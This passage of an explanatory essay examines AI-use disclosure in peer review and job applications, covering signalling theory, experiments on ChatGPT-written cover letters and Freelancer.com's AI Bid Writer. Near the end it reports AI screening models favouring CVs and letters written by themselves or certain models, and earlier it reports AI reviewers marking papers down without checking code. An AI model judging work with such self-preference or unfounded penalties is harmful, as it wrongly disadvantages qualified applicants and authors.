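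It would be easy to hide AI disclosures from reviewers until after the decision. ICLR already collects some of this information in its submission form, but it also requires a disclosure section in the paper, where reviewers can see it. Moving that section to the form until then would remove the most direct source of a penalty, although reviewers could still suspect AI use from the writing style.

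Leung objects that reviewers need to know about AI use, as they do about conflicts of interest and funding sources. She argues that a precise statement helps them focus their limited time on the parts of a paper that need the most attention. Her argument is strong when AI is used in the research itself. If AI classified 5,000 patient records, reviewers must know that to judge the study, so the methods section should report it whatever the rules for disclosure statements. But the argument is weak for grammar correction, because knowing about it gives reviewers nothing to check.

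Disclosure is hardest to handle when an AI agent planned and ran the experiments. Reviewers have the most reason to look closely at such papers, and three of the six AI reviewers marked them down without checking any code or data. A journal could show the disclosure statement only to a separate technical checker, who runs the code, inspects the data and reports any faults to the reviewers. The methods section would still describe the procedure and name any model that another team would need to repeat it, which may reveal some of the AI's role. But reviewers would have the checker's findings, so they would have less need to guess from the disclosure whether the experiments were sound.

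## Disclosure rules in hiring

Employers have long used cover letters to judge an applicant's enthusiasm, which is much harder to verify than the data behind a journal paper. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues report in *Labor Market Signals* that recruiters mainly read letters for the applicant's motivation, command of language, and match with the job and the organisation. In under a minute, a chatbot can now write a letter that looks good on all three.

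### Cover letters as signals

Economists call a cover letter a signal, something employers can see that indicates a quality they can't. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal is credible when people who have the quality can produce it more easily than people who don't. Suppose a strong applicant can write a convincing letter in one hour and a weak applicant needs five. If each is willing to spend up to three hours to get an interview, only the strong applicant will write a convincing letter, and the employer can rely on it. If AI cuts the time to 10 minutes for the strong applicant and 20 for the weak one, both will write convincing letters, and the employer can't use the letters to tell them apart.

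The strong applicant could try to stand out with an even better letter. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that the letter has to be so good that weaker applicants won't try to match it even with AI, and that this can take more effort than AI saved.

Some writing help doesn't weaken the signal. CIPD's *Algorithmic writing assistance on résumés increases hires* describes a 2021 experiment on an online labour market. Applicants who had writing help were hired 8% more often, and there was no evidence that it misled employers into hiring less qualified people. The tool suggested corrections to text that applicants had already written. Such corrections can make a good programmer's skills easier to see, but a chatbot can also supply the content.

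### What employers allow

In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic told applicants "please do not use AI assistants during the application process", according to HCAMag's *Anthropic bans AI job applications*. It wanted to understand their personal interest in the company and assess their communication skills without AI. By July, applicants could refine their CVs and cover letters with AI, but still couldn't use it in most assessments and live interviews unless told otherwise (Dataconomy, 2025). Anthropic's guidance also asks candidates to be transparent.

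The University of Warwick's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the recruitment process and guidance for candidates* advises employers to say clearly which uses of AI they accept, such as "checking, but not creating" the first version of an application. It also warns them against rewarding sophisticated grammar and vocabulary unless they are selecting for those skills.

Employers can't easily enforce disclosure rules by reading cover letters, though 74% of hiring managers in a survey by the CV-building company CV Genius said they could spot AI in an application (cited in Fortune, 2025). About 80% disliked AI-generated CVs and cover letters, so applicants have some reason not to disclose that they used AI. Few recruiters may be checking, however. In a Dutch survey reported by Recruitment Tech, 14% of professionals assessed whether a cover letter seemed AI-generated, and 6% did so for CVs.

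### Applying with and without ChatGPT

In spring 2024, Abbas Nejad and colleagues, four economists at Tilburg University, tested how AI affects real cover letters. They recruited 137 students who were about to graduate and looking for work. Each student wrote a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen half of them could use ChatGPT 3.5 and watched a short video guide to writing prompts. The others watched a guide to LinkedIn and had no access to chatbots. The three best letters won cash prizes, and recruiters could ask to contact promising applicants.

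Two recruiters from the chosen company rated each application without knowing about the two groups. The table shows how access to ChatGPT changed their ratings.

| Part of the letter | Change in standard deviations | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | +0.25 | Yes |
| Closing | +0.28 | Yes |
| Layout and clarity | +0.16 | No |
| Motivation | +0.15 | No |
| Experience | +0.08 | No |
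| Whole letter | +0.22 | Borderline |

Better letters did not reliably raise recruiters' ratings of how likely they were to invite an applicant to an interview. The experiment did not track actual invitations. Without ChatGPT, 28% of the ratings indicated a high chance of an interview. The estimated effect of ChatGPT on this share was almost zero, but the experiment was small. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the share with ChatGPT runs from 14% to 48%.

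Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain the result by what recruiters care about. Interview ratings depended most on the motivation section and on clarity, and ChatGPT didn't reliably improve either, even though students asked for help with motivation in 73% of their conversations. Clarity hardly changed because ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by 37% but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The explanation is plausible, but the difference between the gains for motivation and for the closing is small enough that it could be due to chance.

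Access to ChatGPT improved the weakest letters most. It raised the introduction's rating by 0.43 standard deviations at the bottom tenth of the range, compared with 0.08 at the top tenth. The letters therefore became more alike, which makes it harder for employers to tell applicants apart.

ChatGPT also replaced some of the research that a tailored letter is supposed to show. Students with access to it visited 38% fewer websites, and 85% of their conversations with it included questions about the company.

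### Recruiters who knew who had used AI

Abbas Nejad and colleagues then hired 401 recruiters through the research website Prolific to judge some of these letters. They chose six written with ChatGPT and six without, each set with two weak, two average and two strong letters according to the companies' ratings. Each recruiter read five of them. The researchers told one group nothing about AI, another that some of the letters involved ChatGPT, and a third exactly which ones did.

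Recruiters who had to guess whether applicants had used AI were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. More confident recruiters were no more accurate.

Knowing which letters involved ChatGPT did not reliably change the average overall grade recruiters gave. It had a larger effect on the grades of strong letters. The table shows those grades in standard deviations, relative to strong letters written without ChatGPT and judged by recruiters who had no information about AI use.

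| What recruiters knew | Written without ChatGPT | Written with ChatGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI use | 0 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Some letters involved ChatGPT | −0.16 | −0.44 | 0.28 |
| Which letters involved ChatGPT | +0.09 | −0.35 | 0.44 |

Strong letters written without ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher, and had about 2.3 times the odds of a high interview rating, when recruiters knew for certain that ChatGPT wasn't used than when they knew only that some letters involved AI. Grades for the letters written with ChatGPT didn't change reliably. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward people for not using AI but don't punish those who use it.

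But this reward depends on which recruiters are compared. Those who knew nothing about AI use graded the strong human-written letters only 0.09 points lower than those who knew everything, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing for certain that a letter was human-written may therefore have removed a suspicion that the researchers had created by mentioning ChatGPT. Recruiters with no information already graded the strong human-written letters 0.48 points higher than the strong letters written with AI, so the gap can't come from the label alone. There were only two strong letters of each kind, and the human-written ones may have been better.

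### A human-written premium or a disclosure penalty

As with the advertisements described earlier, the gap between human and AI-assisted letters can come from a premium for human work, a penalty for disclosed AI use, or both. How much each contributes depends on what recruiters assume about unlabelled letters, and the Tilburg experiment allows a rough estimate.

Suppose recruiters would give a letter 7.5 out of 10 if they knew it was human and 6.5 if they knew it involved AI. If they believe that a share *s* of applicants use AI, and average the two scores accordingly, an unlabelled letter gets 7.5 − *s*. The gap of one point then splits as follows:

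premium for proven human work = *s*

penalty for disclosed AI use = 1 − *s*

The recruiters in the experiment believed that 61% of applicants used AI. With that belief, an applicant would gain 0.61 points by proving that they worked unaided (the premium) and lose 0.39 by disclosing AI use (the penalty). If the recruiters believed that 95% used AI, the penalty would be only 0.05 points, but the premium would be 0.95.

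A premium for proof of unaided work can still keep applicants who use AI from getting an interview. If two applicants would otherwise both score 7 and one interview place is left, the one with proof gets it, even though nobody lowered the other's score.

The premium also requires proof that an applicant worked without AI. Abbas Nejad and colleagues knew who had used ChatGPT because they controlled access to it, but an employer would have only the applicant's word. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants use AI and only 20 of them admit it. The other 40 would say they hadn't used it, as would the 40 who really hadn't, so half of those 80 statements would be false. Recruiters would have little reason to reward such statements, and the only AI users they could identify would be the 20 who admitted it.

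### What happened on Freelancer.com

In April 2023, the job platform Freelancer.com introduced the AI Bid Writer, which drafts a cover letter for a specific job with one click. Employers couldn't see who used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2026) analysed about 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from before and after the launch. The tool was available only on some membership plans, so Cui, Dias and Ye could compare workers with and without access.

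Among eligible workers, 64.6% tried the tool at least once, and 16.8% of all letters submitted after the launch used it. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute.

Cui and colleagues measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job advertisement by comparing the distinctive words in the two texts. Access to the tool raised this measure by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. The gains were smaller for workers whose earlier letters had been well tailored.

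The effect on callbacks, meaning private chats that an employer starts with an applicant, was less certain. Access to the tool seemed to raise the chance of a callback by 5.2%, or 0.38 percentage points, but the estimate was not robust to plausible changes in the researchers' assumptions.

The clearest change was in how employers responded to tailored letters. Before the launch, a letter tailored one standard deviation more than average was associated with a 17% higher chance of getting the job. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The callback link weakened more among employers who had recently hired on the platform (51%) than among those who had not (about 28%).

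The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for workers who didn't use the tool, falling by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, since GPT-4 had come out a month earlier. Still, the result fits the idea that honest writers lose credit when employers can't tell who had help.

Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work and reviews on the platform. The link between these scores and callbacks grew by 22%. Relying on the scores helps employers but makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring, completed jobs or wages during the months they studied.

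### What strong applicants could lose

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same platform to estimate what would happen if letters carried no information. Before AI became widespread, employers valued a letter tailored one standard deviation better than average as much as a $26 reduction in the bid, with bids ranging from $30 to $250. They had good reason to, because better-tailored letters predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After AI spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion.

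Galdin and Silbert used the earlier data to build a model of the market, then removed the letters from it. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The strong workers lost out partly because they tended to charge more, and employers who can't see that a worker is better have no reason to pay the higher price.

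The 19% fall comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed it. The simulation assumes that letters become worthless and that employers can judge workers only by their bids, reputations and other visible characteristics. Galdin and Silbert estimate that these characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. If so, the shift to reputation that Cui and colleagues found would recover little of the lost information. The stable rate of completed jobs on the platform is more encouraging, but it can't show whether employers still found the best applicants.

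### Disclosure under a man's and a woman's name

These studies do not show how real employers treat applicants who volunteer that they used AI. In the experiments described earlier, managers tended to think less of colleagues who used AI, unless the managers used it often themselves. The survey of identical CVs suggests that people may judge women who disclose AI use more harshly than men who do.

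*AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) describes an experiment by Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist who founded the think tank Code For Good Now. She had AI write one CV, then showed it to about 1,000 British adults, some under the name "Emily Clarke" and others under "James Clarke". Both groups were told that AI had helped produce it. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question whether Emily could be trusted than James. James's CV had a 97% approval rating, while 76% rated Emily's as strong.

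The survey can't show that disclosure caused the difference, because nobody saw the CVs without the AI statement. Reviewers might have rated Emily lower anyway. The participants were members of the public, not necessarily recruiters, and the survey wasn't academic research. Gen Z men in the survey were 3.5 times as likely to call Emily's CV weak as James's, but this figure is especially uncertain because a sample of 1,000 adults would contain only about 100 men of that age, or 50 for each name.

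A planned University of Michigan experiment, *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment* (Qiu and Wang, 2024), could give much better evidence. Qiu and Wang planned to advertise real research assistant jobs and have 50 doctoral students and 200 human resources professionals judge the applicants. They would vary both whether AI wrote a cover letter and whether the recruiter believed it did. Comparing the recruiters' rankings with the applicants' later performance on a research task would help show whether marking down AI users is a mistake. The trial's registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists the study as "in development" and gives no results.

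### When software reads the application first

An applicant's letter may have to pass an AI screener before a recruiter sees it, and the screener can give AI-assisted letters higher scores while the recruiter gives them lower ones. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' unlabelled letters, it gave higher scores to those it had helped to write.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several AI models rewrite 2,245 human-written CVs from before generative AI became common, then choose between versions. Most models strongly favoured their own version over the human one, even after the researchers accounted for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. Telling the models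 to ignore who wrote a CV, or combining the votes of several models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

Those models are now old, but Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found a related bias in newer ones. They compared cover letters by 11 AI models, with no human-written letters. When the AI screeners saw only the letter, the favourite model's letters scored 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. By comparison, when they saw only the CV, well-suited candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately suited ones.

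Even small advantages can move people across a cut-off. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 well-suited candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst, so applicants who can't pay for a better one may be at a disadvantage.

Suppose an employer's screening software adds 0.3 points for AI-style prose and a recruiter deducts 0.3 points for disclosed AI use. The two adjustments cancel out for an applicant who uses AI and discloses it, while one who doesn't disclose it keeps the extra 0.3 points. An applicant who writes without AI doesn't get the software's extra points, and may never reach the recruiter who would have valued the human writing. An employer who asks applicants to disclose AI use should therefore also test whether its software rewards that use.

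### Disclosure or a better test

Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues call a duty to report AI use promising in *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* (2026), and say the European Union is discussing one. Nearly half of the recruiters in their experiment supported such a duty. But according to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026), Wicker doesn't think mandatory disclosure is an effective solution for now, and expects employers to turn to brief introductory interviews instead.

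The case against mandatory disclosure is stronger in hiring than in a classroom. A teacher can discuss an essay with the student, but most applicants never speak to the employer, who is therefore unlikely to discover a false statement. An applicant who cares only about getting the job will usually do better by not disclosing AI use. As in a language exam, even an honest disclosure doesn't show how well someone writes without AI.

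An employer can learn more from a work sample, a short task taken from the job. The University of Warwick's guidance describes the best predictors of suitability as work samples and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions. If the job involves emailing customers, the employer can give candidates a complaint and 30 minutes to answer it under supervision. Candidates don't need to disclose AI use in such a test, because the employer can ban AI if the job requires unaided writing, or give everyone the same AI tool if staff use one.

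Marking a 30-minute work sample from each of 200 applicants would take about 33 hours at 10 minutes each, and the applicants would spend a total of 100 unpaid hours on the task. Testing only 20 of them would cut the marking to about three hours, but the employer would first have to choose the 20. Choosing them by past employer or reputation would favour people who already have good jobs. Asking a few factual questions about relevant skills would be fairer to newcomers, and the work sample could later expose false answers. Candidates who rely on AI because of a disability may need to use it even when the task bans it for others.

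In Vaccari's model, more verification can leave an employer with less information about applicants. A longer supervised trial can lead the company that sells AI help to change its prices and tools to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and the weaker applicants can then imitate the stronger ones. This result depends on a single seller that designs its product around such applications, which poorly describes today's chatbots. It is a better argument against using short trials and still deciding by the cover letter than against relying on the trial itself.

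Disclosure is more useful for work that candidates do at home, such as a writing portfolio. An employer who knows that AI drafted a report can ask the candidate which parts she changed and why, and can give her a similar report to edit during the interview. Everyone on the shortlist should take this editing test, including those who say they used no AI, so that candidates who disclose don't face an extra test.
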